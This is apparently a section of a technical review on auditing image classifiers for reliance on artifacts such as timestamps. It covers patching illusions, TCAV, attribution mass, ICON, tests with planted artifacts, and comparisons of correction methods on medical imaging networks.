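The patch along (1, 1)/√2 moves the activations by (1.5, 1.5), so half of the timestamp's shift in a2 becomes a change of 1.5 in a1. Printing a timestamp never causes this change in a1. The head doubles it, producing an effect of 3, the largest that a patch along any direction can have here, even though the timestamp itself has no effect in this network.

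An auditor can easily end up with this direction by accident. Suppose timestamps occur only on melanomas, and a1 is 3 higher for melanomas than for harmless lesions. The difference of means between timestamped and other images is then (3, 3). Scaled to length 1, this is the d that produces the false effect.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but doesn't vary with the input. In the example, a2 is disconnected and a1 is dormant with respect to the timestamp. Patching uses the variation in the disconnected part to activate the dormant part.

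They found a case in the language model GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people and then have one of them give something away. The model has to complete each sentence with the other person's name. They patched activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name this removed. They focused on one internal layer to which earlier work had assigned no significant role in the task, and found a direction there with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended.

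Patching the whole layer increased the model's preference for the right answer by 8%, while patching only the learned direction reduced it by 46.7%. At least three quarters of the layer's 3,072 dimensions don't affect the rest of the model, so a learned direction can include a lot of variation that is disconnected from the output. When the researchers deleted the disconnected part of the direction and patched what remained, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the full learned direction changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, so counting only changed choices would have missed most of its effect.

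By contrast, a direction learned on the model's main pathway, which carries information from layer to layer, kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, removing 127.5% of the preference instead of 140.7%. Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of name order and argue that directions on this pathway are less prone to the illusion.

The same test suits the last layer of an image classifier. A ResNet-18 trained on the eight classes of ISIC 2019 has 512 pooled activations and eight logits, so at least 504 dimensions of the pooled layer cannot affect any logit. The auditor can split h into a part in the span of the eight weight vectors and a part orthogonal to all of them. If most of the effect of patching disappears when the orthogonal part is removed, the effect probably comes from variation that the classifier does not use.

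### Learned directions that exceed the whole state

Most of the evidence on patching comes from language models. The algebra above applies to any differentiable head, but it doesn't establish how often or how strongly these effects appear in image classifiers.

Tanyel and Ayvaz studied 14 language models on 90 tasks, mostly choices between two words. When DAS training rewarded a larger change in the output, patching the learned direction usually had more effect than patching the whole state. In one small model, on a film-review task, patching the learned direction in the last activations before the output changed the result 2.98 times as much as patching all of those activations.

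The geometry explains the excess. If θ is the angle between the gradient and the average shift, the largest effect of one direction, relative to the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

The median angle in the two-answer tasks was 79.7°, for which the formula gives a factor of about 3.3. At 90° the whole-state effect is 0, but a single direction can still have an effect, as in the lesion and timestamp example.

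The excess therefore depends on which direction the method selects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole-state effect instead of maximising the change, most of the excess disappeared. They examined 4,630 places inside the networks where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. The maximising version of DAS found a direction with a significant effect at 4,300 of them, though most of these effects were small.

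The difference of means, which is not trained on the output, did not have this problem. Its effects, summed over all places outside one task, came to 0.88 times the whole-state effect. The direction halfway between the difference of means and the gradient is also untrained, but it gave 2.11 times the whole-state effect. Pattern CAVs are differences of means, so the 0.88 result is reassuring for them, but only if the two groups of inputs differ only in the concept. A difference of means computed from confounded data can contain the lesion component that produced the false effect of 3.

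Methods can rank higher in published comparisons because of the excess. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, ranks methods by how strongly their patches change the output, and DAS ranks first. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculated that DAS's median score was two to three times that of whole-state patching at every model size. A high rank may therefore show that a method finds directions with large effects, rather than that the network uses the concept.

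They propose a check for any learned direction:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same place, with a confidence interval. Inside a language model, where patching one word may leave the information available at another, they also test the place together with one other region and take the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect divided by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the method that chose the direction.
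3. If the learned effect is above zero but the whole-state effect is not, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses this place.

They also recommend a test specific to language models that holds the attention between words fixed to see whether the effect depends on it. The whole check takes at most five reruns per pair of inputs.

The check depends only on the size of an effect, so it can miss a misleading direction whose effect is the right size. Makelov and colleagues built a network that turns an input x into the activations (x, 0, x) and outputs 2·a2 + a3, which equals x. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output exactly as much as patching the whole state, although the output ignores a1 and the input never changes a2. The ratio of the two effects is 1, so the check does not flag the direction.

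A ratio above 1 does not prove an illusion either. The direction Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful removed 140.7% of the model's preference, compared with 123.6% for whole-state patching.

Researchers disagree about whether "illusion" is the right name for this effect. Makelov and colleagues argue that directions like the one in GPT-2 Small would appear in nearly every internal layer between two communicating parts of a model, and that it is implausible that all those layers represent the concept with effects that happen to cancel. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can be meaningful. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote them as saying that a well-supported case is "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The small network with three activations gives this view some support. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating its middle layer makes the illusory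 direction the faithful one, so which direction counts as illusory in that network depends on the choice of axes. They reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

Tanyel and Ayvaz do not take a side, because whole-state patching measures what the network produces but does not determine how to interpret the rest. The dispute matters less for the narrower question of whether a classifier uses a timestamp. If printing the timestamp does not change the classifier's output, the classifier does not use it on those images, even if patching along some direction does. The patch may still show what the classifier would do if another input activated the dormant part.

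An auditor who can print the timestamp on an image can measure the whole-state effect that way, then patch along h to measure how much of that effect depends on h. If printing the timestamp has an effect of 4 and patching along h has an effect of 1, then to first order three quarters of the timestamp's effect comes from the rest of the shift in the state.

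## Tests on classifiers whose reliance is known

Nobody knows how strongly a real classifier relies on a ruler, so an auditor cannot tell whether a TCAV score of 0.9 or an attribution mass of 0.3 accurately reflects that reliance. Researchers therefore train classifiers in which they control how strongly the classifier relies on an artifact, and check the measures against them.

### Planting an artifact at a controlled rate

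The researcher picks an artifact that a program can insert, such as a timestamp, and trains several networks that differ in how many of one class's training images carry it. For example, the timestamp might be on none of the melanoma images for the first network, 10% for the second, 20% for the third, and so on. The researcher then measures how much each network relies on the timestamp by testing it on images with and without it, and computes the measure under evaluation for every network on the same audit images. A good measure rises with reliance and stays low for the network trained without the timestamp.

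Tests usually measure a classifier's true reliance through its accuracy, in one of two ways. The first puts the artifact on images of the wrong class and records how much accuracy the network loses, as biased-test accuracy does. The second compares accuracy on test images that follow the training pattern with accuracy on clean images. The gap between these two accuracies depends on how common the artifact is in the test set as well as on the network. Suppose two networks both recognise every melanoma with a timestamp and 60% of those without one, so they rely on the timestamp equally. If 10% of the melanomas in the first network's test set have a timestamp, the timestamps raise its accuracy on melanomas by 4 percentage points. If 90% of those in the second network's test set have one, the increase is 36 points. The gap therefore puts networks in a plausible order but exaggerates the differences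 between them.

Pasting can also change the output of a network that never learned the artifact. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, warn that a solid black fill creates an unnatural patch that may itself affect the network. A black surround like the view through a microscope also hides the corners of the picture. Some of the lost accuracy then comes from damage to the image, which can be measured by inserting the artifact into images given to a network trained without it. A pasted artifact also tends to look the same in every picture, which makes it easier to learn than real rulers, so a measure that detects the pasted artifact may still miss real rulers.

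### Earlier tests with one biased network

The first tests compared a few networks and did not vary the rate. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network labeled 97% of pictures of empty sky or empty forest with the animal paired with that background, so it had learned the backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that puts all relevance on the background, using a similarity index that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

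They concluded that heatmaps can reveal a background artifact. But these scores come only from the network that used the background, so they do not show how heatmaps would look for a network that ignores it. Heatmaps also gave people only limited help. In a study with 54 participants, the median willingness to recommend the biased network was 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, depending on the attribution method, and some participants still recommended it.

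In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To measure a network's reliance on an artifact, they inserted it into artifact-free images that the network assigned to other classes. The spurious score is the fraction of these images that switched to the artifact's class. They counted a network as biased if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts. Requiring a low score gives a stronger guarantee that a network is normal than never having shown it the artifact, because the test would expose a network that reacts to the pasted patch itself.

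The table shows how closely the heatmaps matched an ideal map with all relevance on the tag.

| Attribution method | Hand X-rays, biased network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, biased network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

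SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass through the ReLUs. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag better for the network that ignored the tag than for the one that used it. Relevance on the tag is therefore not enough to conclude that a classifier uses it. The similarity index is cruder than attribution mass because it compares whole pictures, but the same problem could affect both.

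TCAV did better in the 2022 tests. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but not the blur. Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that it raises fewer false alarms than heatmaps. Their evidence for this is hard to interpret, because in their table a statistical test could not distinguish the scores of normal and biased networks, and they define such similarity as a sign of false alarms. In a second study, with 200 participants, people who didn't know which artifact to look for could not reliably reject a biased model. Among those who did know, only the TCAV users rejected it. Their median rating was 2, compared with 4 for people who saw only the predictions.

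### Ten skin-lesion classifiers

Rane and colleagues tested whether measures meet both requirements, rising with reliance and staying low without it. They removed the 795 images in ISIC 2019 that already showed a microscope lens, then inserted an artificial lens into 0% to 90% of the melanomas, in steps of 10%. They trained a VGG-16 on each of the ten versions. The accuracy gap grew from 0.2 percentage points at 10% to 7.0 at 90%. They used balanced accuracy, which averages over the diagnoses, so an artifact on a single diagnosis can change it only a little. They audited all ten networks on the same 2,459 test images, with the artificial lens on 10% of the melanomas.

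Their own method, ICON, measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the others. It finds the combination of concepts and the direction in the activations that vary together most strongly, subtracts both, and repeats. The diagnosis is one of the concepts. When several concepts explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the one with the largest weight. A timestamp that accompanies melanoma is therefore assigned little variance if the diagnosis explains the activations better.

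In the logits, the microscope's share of the variance explained by the listed concepts rose from about 0% for the clean network to 43% for the network trained at 90%. The nine artifacts and nine diagnoses on the list left about 55% of the total variance in the logits unexplained for the clean network and 42% for the network trained at 40%. In every hidden layer tested, they left about 80% or more unexplained.

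For comparison, Rane and colleagues scored linear probes, filter CAVs and pattern CAVs. Their CAV score is

s = |TCAV − 0.5| / 0.5,

which is delta-TCAV multiplied by two, so it runs from 0 to 1. They then divide each concept's score by the sum of the scores of all 18 concepts and diagnoses. If all 18 had the same score, each would get a share of 5.6%.

The clean network was trained on images without the microscope, so its share should have been near zero. The researchers audited it on nine datasets in which the correlation between microscope and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's share stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The probe's share rose with the correlation, up to 12%, although the network did not change. The shares for both kinds of CAV stayed high and fluctuated.

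A second test used a timestamp that appeared in none of the training sets. The researchers audited the network whose training set had the microscope on 40% of melanomas, and raised the correlation between timestamp and microscope from 0.32 to 0.95. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. The pattern CAV gave it about 9% throughout, while the filter CAV's share varied between 0.5% and 11% from one dataset to the next.

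These false alarms conflict with the favourable 2022 verdict on TCAV. Correlation in the audit images is one possible reason. It explains the probe's results well, because the probe's share followed the correlation, but the CAV shares in the clean network did not. The choice of layer may matter more. Rane and colleagues don't specify which class's output they differentiate, but if it is a single logit, the head at the logit layer is linear, so s is 1 there for every concept, even on uncorrelated data. Misaligned filter CAVs are another source of error, but pattern CAVs raised false alarms too.

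The clean network's zero reliance is also an assumption. The network cannot have learned that a microscope indicates melanoma, but it might still react to a black surround. A spurious score would have shown whether it does.

### What ICON's share measures

Although ICON succeeds in these tests, it doesn't directly measure use, because at an inner layer it depends only on the activations, not on the head. In the two-number classifier, suppose half of the images have a timestamp and the lesion activation a1 varies independently of it with a variance of 1. ICON rescales every activation to the same variance, so the timestamp explains all of the variance in a2, none in a1, and 50% in the layer as a whole, whichever head follows.

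The share at the output does depend on the head. The timestamp adds 4 to Head A's output, which creates a variance of 4, so the timestamp's share is 4/5, or 80%. With Head C, its share is about 0.02%. The output share also depends on the audit images. If only 1% of them have the timestamp, the share for Head A drops to 14%, although the insertion effect is still 4. An auditor can compare two classifiers by their ICON shares only if both process the same images, as the ten networks did.

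Rane and colleagues also tested ICON on artificial images that a program drew from a list of causes. They calculated the share of a layer's variance that each cause produced and used it as the true answer. ICON's error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers before the output, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, an ordinary regression method was slightly better, at 0.14 against ICON's 0.15. ICON also estimates a share of variance, but the researchers acknowledge that CAV and probe scores are on a different scale, which accounts for part of their error.

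Retraining is a check that doesn't favour ICON in this way. A network trained to detect binge drinking from brain scans was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When the researchers trained another network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of the first network's advantage over guessing did depend on the correlation with sex.

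### Scores for the real concepts

Tokas and colleagues designed a graded test based on the idea that a network that relies more on an artifact should rely less on the things it is supposed to recognise. They put a solid block of colour, one colour per class, at a fixed position in 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the training images, and trained a classifier at each of the 11 rates. They did this for photographs of faces and for photographs of objects and scenes.

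The paper scored 26 facial attributes in one dataset and 103 concepts in the other, but not the colour block itself. It averaged the absolute scores at each rate and correlated the averages with the block's effect on accuracy. A correct measure should give a strong positive correlation, because scores for real concepts should fall as the network relies more on the block. The paper is inconsistent about whether it measures this effect as accuracy on clean images or as the gap between clean and biased accuracy.

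TCAV's correlation was 0.27 for faces (p = 0.42) and −0.42 for objects and scenes (p = 0.20), so neither differs reliably from zero. Hide and Seek, the method proposed in the same paper, reached 0.85 and 0.82. It covers the image region that contains a concept and measures the drop in the predicted probability, which is close to the reverse of an insertion effect.

TCAV's weak result shows that its scores for real concepts do not shrink when the network relies on them less. This is expected, because the score does not depend on the size of a concept's influence. The result does not show that TCAV would have missed the colour block. Unless the researchers subtracted the no-influence value of 0.5 before averaging, a concept that the network had stopped using would still contribute 0.5 to the average.

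Hide and Seek has an advantage in this test that has little to do with the block. Once a classifier fails on clean images, covering a real concept hardly changes its output, so the results of a method that measures output changes will track clean accuracy almost automatically.

In a separate comparison, Tokas and colleagues blacked out each concept using segmentation masks and took the drop in the class's probability as the true effect. The rank correlation between TCAV scores and these effects was 0.19 to 0.32 for three face networks and 0.03 to 0.12 for three networks on objects and scenes. Hide and Seek had higher correlations for all six networks, from 0.26 to 0.62, but the comparison partly favors it because it also works by covering regions. TCAV's near-zero correlation on objects and scenes is still informative, because blacking out a region is a direct, if imperfect, test of whether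 a network uses a concept.

### Suppressing the directions a gradient flags

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, checked a measure by suppressing the directions it flagged and seeing whether accuracy improved. They didn't tell it which artifact to look for. They split the activations of image patches into a small number of directions, under the condition that an image can contain a direction only in a positive amount or not at all. Then they took the misclassified images, moved their activations one step in the direction that lowers the loss,

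a′ = a − d∇L,

and recorded which directions appeared or disappeared. Here L is the loss for the correct class and d is a large fixed step size.

Suppose a network trained mostly on waterbirds over water mistakes a waterbird over land for a landbird. The bird is already in the picture, so the step should mainly add water. If the network mistakes a landbird over water for a waterbird, the step should remove water. For each class, a direction's bias score is the average of two numbers: the increase in how often the direction is present after the step on images the network wrongly rejected, and the decrease on images it wrongly accepted. The researchers flag every direction that scores above 0.55.

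Like TCAV, the score uses gradients, but it takes them from misclassified images rather than from all images of a class. In a two-class network with a linear head, the loss gradient for every image lies along the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, so the step adds or removes whatever the head weighs most heavily. Using errors helps separate artifacts from real evidence in this case, because a wrongly rejected image often already contains the real evidence.

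They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, the background matched the bird. Suppressing the flagged directions in a ResNet-18, without retraining, had the effects shown here. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. For a ResNet-50 trained to detect blond hair, the groups are the four combinations of hair colour and sex.

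| Treatment | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | Blond hair, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Suppress flagged directions | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| Suppress the same number at random | 43.7% | 45.4% |

The random control makes the Waterbirds result convincing, and the patches that most strongly activated the flagged directions were mostly background. The evidence for blond hair is weaker. The random control varied a lot between runs, and the flagged directions correlated only weakly with the person's sex, the planted attribute. Many of them responded to hair length, lips or eye make-up. Removing them helped the worst group, so the network apparently used them, but the experiment does not show how much of its reliance on sex depends on them.

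The method failed on coloured handwritten digits, where each digit had its own colour in 95% of the training images. Suppressing the flagged directions lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the audit images. Random suppression lowered it further, to between 4.6% and 19.1%. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape share directions in this network, so removing one damages the other. Such damage also makes ablation effects hard to interpret. The method also produced false alarms in networks trained on digits whose colour was unrelated to the digit, flagging one or two directions on average at the 0.55 threshold, although none scored above 0.7.

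### Heatmaps on the training images

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) includes a graded test of attribution shares. Its heatmaps mark pixels in the training images instead of the test image. For a given test image, Bacha and George look for training images whose effect on the network's weights is most similar, or most opposed, to the effect of training on the test image. They measure this by the cosine similarity between the two images' loss gradients with respect to the weights. They then differentiate that similarity with respect to the training image's pixels to show where in the image the influence originates.

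Researchers trained a small network on photographs of dogs, ships and cars, with a coloured square in the corner of some of the dog images. They repeated this with the square on 17 different shares of the dog images, from 0% to 100%. To measure reliance, they put the square on ships and counted how many the network still recognised. This measures reliance directly, since the square points to the wrong class and every network gets the same test. Accuracy on these ships fell as the share rose. Accuracy on dogs without the square also fell, but it stayed fairly high until nearly all the training dogs had the square.

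For five ships with the square at each rate, they found the ten training images that most opposed the correct answer, and computed what share of those images' most salient 10% of pixels lay inside the square. This share rose with the rate, so it passed the test that it should increase with reliance. But some of the rise may be automatic, because few training dogs have a square at low rates, so fewer of the ten images can contribute to the share. Comparing only training images that have the square would remove this effect.

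A related experiment shows why the choice of image matters. Bacha and George trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square on the training images of sheep. The network then often classified a sheep without the square as a cow. On one such test image, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, since there was no square to mark. Heatmaps for the training images did mark the square, but computing them requires the training data, which the auditor of a purchased classifier may not have.

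## What the measures report about corrected classifiers

When an auditor compares a corrected classifier with the original, every measure of reliance on the artifact should have improved. Dreyer and colleagues, Pahde and colleagues and *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* each applied several measures to the same corrected networks. The three studies share several authors and nearly the same design. In most of their experiments the measures move in the same direction, but they often show different amounts of improvement, and occasionally one shows an improvement where another shows none.

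### How the comparisons work

The researchers first train a network on images with an artifact planted in one class. They then briefly continue training several copies, one with each correction and one with none, and measure each copy's accuracy on clean and biased test images. A network that ignores the artifact should have about the same accuracy on both, so the gap between the two accuracies is the closest thing here to a known answer. The gap is safer than biased-test accuracy alone because some corrections also lower clean accuracy.

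Dreyer and colleagues used three networks (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0) and four image collections. In Bone Age, a set of children's hand X-rays, they brightened images from one age group. In ISIC 2019, they hid a barely visible text message in the least significant bits of the pixel values. In ImageNet, they printed a timestamp on images of one class, the tench, a kind of fish. The celebrity photographs of CelebA already contain an artifact, because people with a visible collar are rarely blond. The biased test set for CelebA is the part of the original test set with collars. The gap is less reliable for CelebA because this part shows different people from the rest.

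### Accuracy and TCAV scores for 48 corrections

The published results cover 48 corrected networks, four for each of the twelve combinations. In 39 of them, biased-test accuracy and delta-TCAV both improved or both got worse. In five, only accuracy changed, and in one, neither measure changed. The two measures moved in opposite directions in the other three, all trained on the face photographs.

The same correction also tends to do best on both measures. RR-ClArC has the best or tied-best biased-test accuracy in every setting and the lowest delta-TCAV in ten of the twelve. But RR-ClArC trains the network to make the derivative along h small, so a good TCAV score is partly built into the method. Among the other three corrections, the one with the highest accuracy also has the lowest delta-TCAV in seven of the twelve settings, counting a tie, compared with about four expected by chance.

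The size of the change is much less consistent than its direction, as these cases show.

| Network and artifact | Correction | Clean accuracy | Biased-test accuracy | TCAV score | delta-TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | None | 73.9% | 53.2% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| | A-ClArC | 71.4% | 69.9% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| | RR-ClArC | 73.9% | 70.8% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | None | 78.2% | 44.3% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
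| | P-ClArC | 65.2% | 35.1% | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| VGG-16, timestamp | None | 68.7% | 43.5% | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| | P-ClArC | 68.3% | 62.6% | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, collar | None | 96.8% | 58.3% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| | RRR | 95.5% | 74.7% | 0.92 | 0.42 |

For the timestamp in EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC and RR-ClArC reach almost the same biased-test accuracy. The timestamp lowers the network's accuracy by 20.7 percentage points before correction, 1.5 after A-ClArC and 3.1 after RR-ClArC. A-ClArC does slightly better by this measure, yet its TCAV score of 0.90 suggests that the network still relies on the timestamp in nine images out of ten. Dreyer and colleagues conclude from such scores that corrections that work on activations mostly reduce sensitivity only slightly, but the accuracies for this network do not support that conclusion.

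On the brightened X-rays, P-ClArC lowers the TCAV score from 0.90 to 0.02. An auditor who takes a high score to mean that the classifier relies on the artifact, and a low score to mean that it doesn't, would call the correction a success, although biased-test accuracy fell by nine points. The auditor would avoid this mistake by using delta-TCAV, which rises from 0.40 to 0.48. Most of the lost accuracy is general damage to the classifier, because clean accuracy also fell by 13 points and the gap between clean and biased-test accuracy narrowed from 34 points to 30.

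In the VGG-16, P-ClArC shrinks the gap from 25 points to 6, with almost no loss on clean images. The TCAV score falls from 0.63 to 0.37, which is as far below 0.5 as the original was above it, so delta-TCAV stays at 0.13. The ResNet-18 trained on faces shows a bigger reversal, from 0.21 to 0.92 after RRR. The original score fits a network that treats a collar as evidence against blond hair, and the new score looks as if a collar were now strong evidence for it. Accuracy on people with collars rose by 16 points.

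P-ClArC can also sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy without changing its TCAV score. In the EfficientNet-B0 trained on skin lesions, it cut clean accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7% and biased-test accuracy from 62.9% to 29.6%, while the TCAV score stayed at 1.00.

Even clean accuracy can hide damage when a network has many classes. Dreyer and colleagues selected ImageNet classes, such as "digital clock" and "scoreboard", whose output rises strongly when a timestamp appears in the picture. In the VGG-16, A-ClArC and P-ClArC lowered overall clean accuracy by 1.0 and 0.4 points, but accuracy on the selected classes dropped substantially. RRR and RR-ClArC, which the researchers had applied only to the tench output, left these classes intact.

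### Attribution mass follows accuracy within one network

Dreyer and colleagues computed their TCAV scores with an estimated direction, so a poor estimate could explain some of the disagreement. Pahde and colleagues rule this out for the scores in their comparison by taking the derivative along Δa, the true shift in each image's own activations. They also report attribution mass, using LRP for convolutional networks.

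They correct each network with RR-ClArC five times, each time using a different kind of CAV as the penalised direction. Four are filter CAVs and the fifth is the pattern CAV. The results for a VGG-16 and the timestamp planted in ISIC 2019 are as follows.

| CAV used for the correction | Clean accuracy | Biased-test accuracy | Attribution mass | delta-TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82% | 28% | 0.62 | 0.14 |
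| Lasso | 82% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Ridge | 82% | 31% | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 81% | 36% | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 82% | 37% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Pattern | 80% | 69% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Attribution mass ranks the six networks in the same order as biased-test accuracy. For the ResNet-50 and the EfficientNet-B0, the two measures never rank two versions in opposite order, although some versions tie. This is the clearest agreement between an explanation-based measure and a behavioural one in any of these studies.

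delta-TCAV does worse. The support vector machine and the pattern CAV lead to the same value, 0.10, but the first network classifies 36% of timestamped images correctly and the second 69%. Logistic regression gets the best delta-TCAV of all, with a biased-test accuracy of 37%.

Attribution mass and accuracy no longer agree when the comparison is between different architectures. The next table shows the same timestamp in four networks, before and after correction with the pattern CAV. The fourth is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. LRP was used only for the convolutional networks, so the ViT's heatmaps come from SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output.

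| Network | Clean accuracy after | Biased-test accuracy | Attribution mass | delta-TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80% | 28% → 69% | 0.62 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 84% | 51% → 71% | 0.46 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.03 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85% | 55% → 72% | 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.39 → 0.05 |
| ViT | 88% | 67% → 73% | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.25 |

The VGG-16 loses more than half of its attribution mass. The ResNet-50 loses only a fifth and gains 20 points of accuracy, and the EfficientNet-B0 loses only an eighth and gains 17 points. A ResNet-18 corrected in the same way gained 19 points, from 54% to 73%, while its attribution mass fell only from 0.30 to 0.28. Its clean accuracy also fell, from 84% to 76%. Levels of attribution mass are no more comparable across networks than changes are. After correction, the EfficientNet-B0 has an attribution mass of 0.48, slightly more than the ResNet-50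 had before correction, although the timestamp lowers the EfficientNet-B0's accuracy by 13 points and lowered the ResNet-50's by 34.

In the ResNet-50, delta-TCAV is only 0.04 before any correction, close to the value for no influence, even though the network's accuracy drops from 85% to 51% when a timestamp appears. In the EfficientNet-B0, delta-TCAV falls by almost 90% after correction, which suggests the correction is nearly complete, whereas the heatmaps suggest it had little effect.

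The ViT gained six points of accuracy but did not improve on either of the other measures. Correcting it with a support vector machine's CAV instead made it worse on all three: biased-test accuracy fell from 67% to 61%, attribution mass rose from 0.15 to 0.22, and delta-TCAV doubled to 0.50.

Delta-TCAV can also be low while much of the artifact's effect remains. In the ResNet-50 trained on brightened X-rays, it fell from 0.14 to 0.01, but biased-test accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, still 19 points below the clean accuracy of 78%.

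The opposite happens with the band-aids that occur naturally in ISIC 2019. Correcting the ResNet-50 lowers its attribution mass on the band-aid from 0.34 to 0.22 and its delta-TCAV from 0.27 to 0.04, but biased-test accuracy rises only from 82% to 83%. Pahde and colleagues explain that the band-aid never affected this network much, since it lowered accuracy by only five points before the correction. Accuracy therefore had little room to improve, so it can't show whether the other two measures are right. The insertion effect would be a more sensitive test.

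### Rankings that contradict each other

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* compares RRR, RR-ClArC, P-ClArC and the conditional version of P-ClArC, which edits only some images. It uses three artifacts: the microscope surround in 20% of the melanomas in ISIC 2019, extra brightness in 10% of the CheXpert chest X-rays that show enlarged hearts, and a timestamp on 10% of the diseased images in HyperKvasir, a collection of pictures from inside the digestive tract.

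For a VGG-16 and the HyperKvasir timestamp, the three measures rank the corrections quite differently.

| Correction | Clean accuracy | Biased-test accuracy | Attribution mass | delta-TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 67% | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| RRR, with exact masks | 97% | 96% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| RR-ClArC | 96% | 95% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| P-ClArC | 78% | 88% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Conditional P-ClArC | 97% | 89% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

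RRR removes nearly all of the timestamp's effect on accuracy and most of the attribution mass on the timestamp, but delta-TCAV stays close to its original value. P-ClArC has the best delta-TCAV and an attribution mass within 0.01 of the best, but the lowest accuracy of the four corrections on the biased test set. An auditor who chose between P-ClArC and RR-ClArC by these two measures would pick P-ClArC, whose accuracy is seven points lower on timestamped images and 18 points lower on clean ones.

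In its discussion, the paper reports this pattern for a different case, the microscope surround in the VGG-16. It states that P-ClArC is best there on attribution mass and delta-TCAV, and attributes the method's poor biased-test accuracy to an edited network's inability to learn a new strategy. The paper's results table contradicts that ranking. P-ClArC has an attribution mass of 0.21 and a delta-TCAV of 0.27, against 0.05 and 0.20 for RRR with exact masks. RRR also has higher biased-test accuracy, 73% against 58%, so it does better on all three measures in that case.

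In the microscope experiment, P-ClArC cuts the VGG-16's accuracy on clean images from 85% to 42%, while the conditional version keeps it at 84%. Attribution mass and delta-TCAV are identical for the two versions, so these internal measures don't reflect the difference in clean accuracy.

In the ResNet-50 with the HyperKvasir timestamp, attribution mass and accuracy rank RR-ClArC and P-ClArC differently. RR-ClArC reaches 96% on the biased test set and P-ClArC 92%, but P-ClArC lowers attribution mass from 0.51 to 0.18, compared with 0.34 for RR-ClArC. Delta-TCAV gives the same ranking as accuracy, with 0.07 for RR-ClArC and 0.11 for P-ClArC. For the microscope surround in the same architecture, RR-ClArC lowers delta-TCAV to 0.00 and raises biased-test accuracy from 28% to 76%, but the surround still reduces the network's accuracy by ten points.

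One experiment in the paper uses heart recordings instead of images, and it shows that accuracy can be misleading. The researchers added a burst of constant signal to half of the recordings of one condition, an enlarged left ventricle. When they inserted the same burst into every test recording, accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, but the false positive rate for this condition rose from almost zero to 43%. Accuracy is averaged over 23 conditions, so a large error on one of them barely changes it. P-ClArC reduced the false positive rate to 2%. It also lowered attribution mass from 0.48 to 0.28, but delta-TCAV rose from 0.06 to 0.10. RRR reduced the false positive rate to 32% and raised attribution mass to 0.57.

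### A derivative of zero

For the vision transformers, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* reports the directional derivative instead of delta-TCAV, so the measure reflects the derivative's size as well as its sign. The disagreement with accuracy is sharper here.

| Artifact | Correction | Clean accuracy | Biased-test accuracy | Attribution mass | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope surround | None | 81% | 27% | 0.16 | 1.47 |
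| | RR-ClArC | 81% | 31% | 0.14 | 0.00 |
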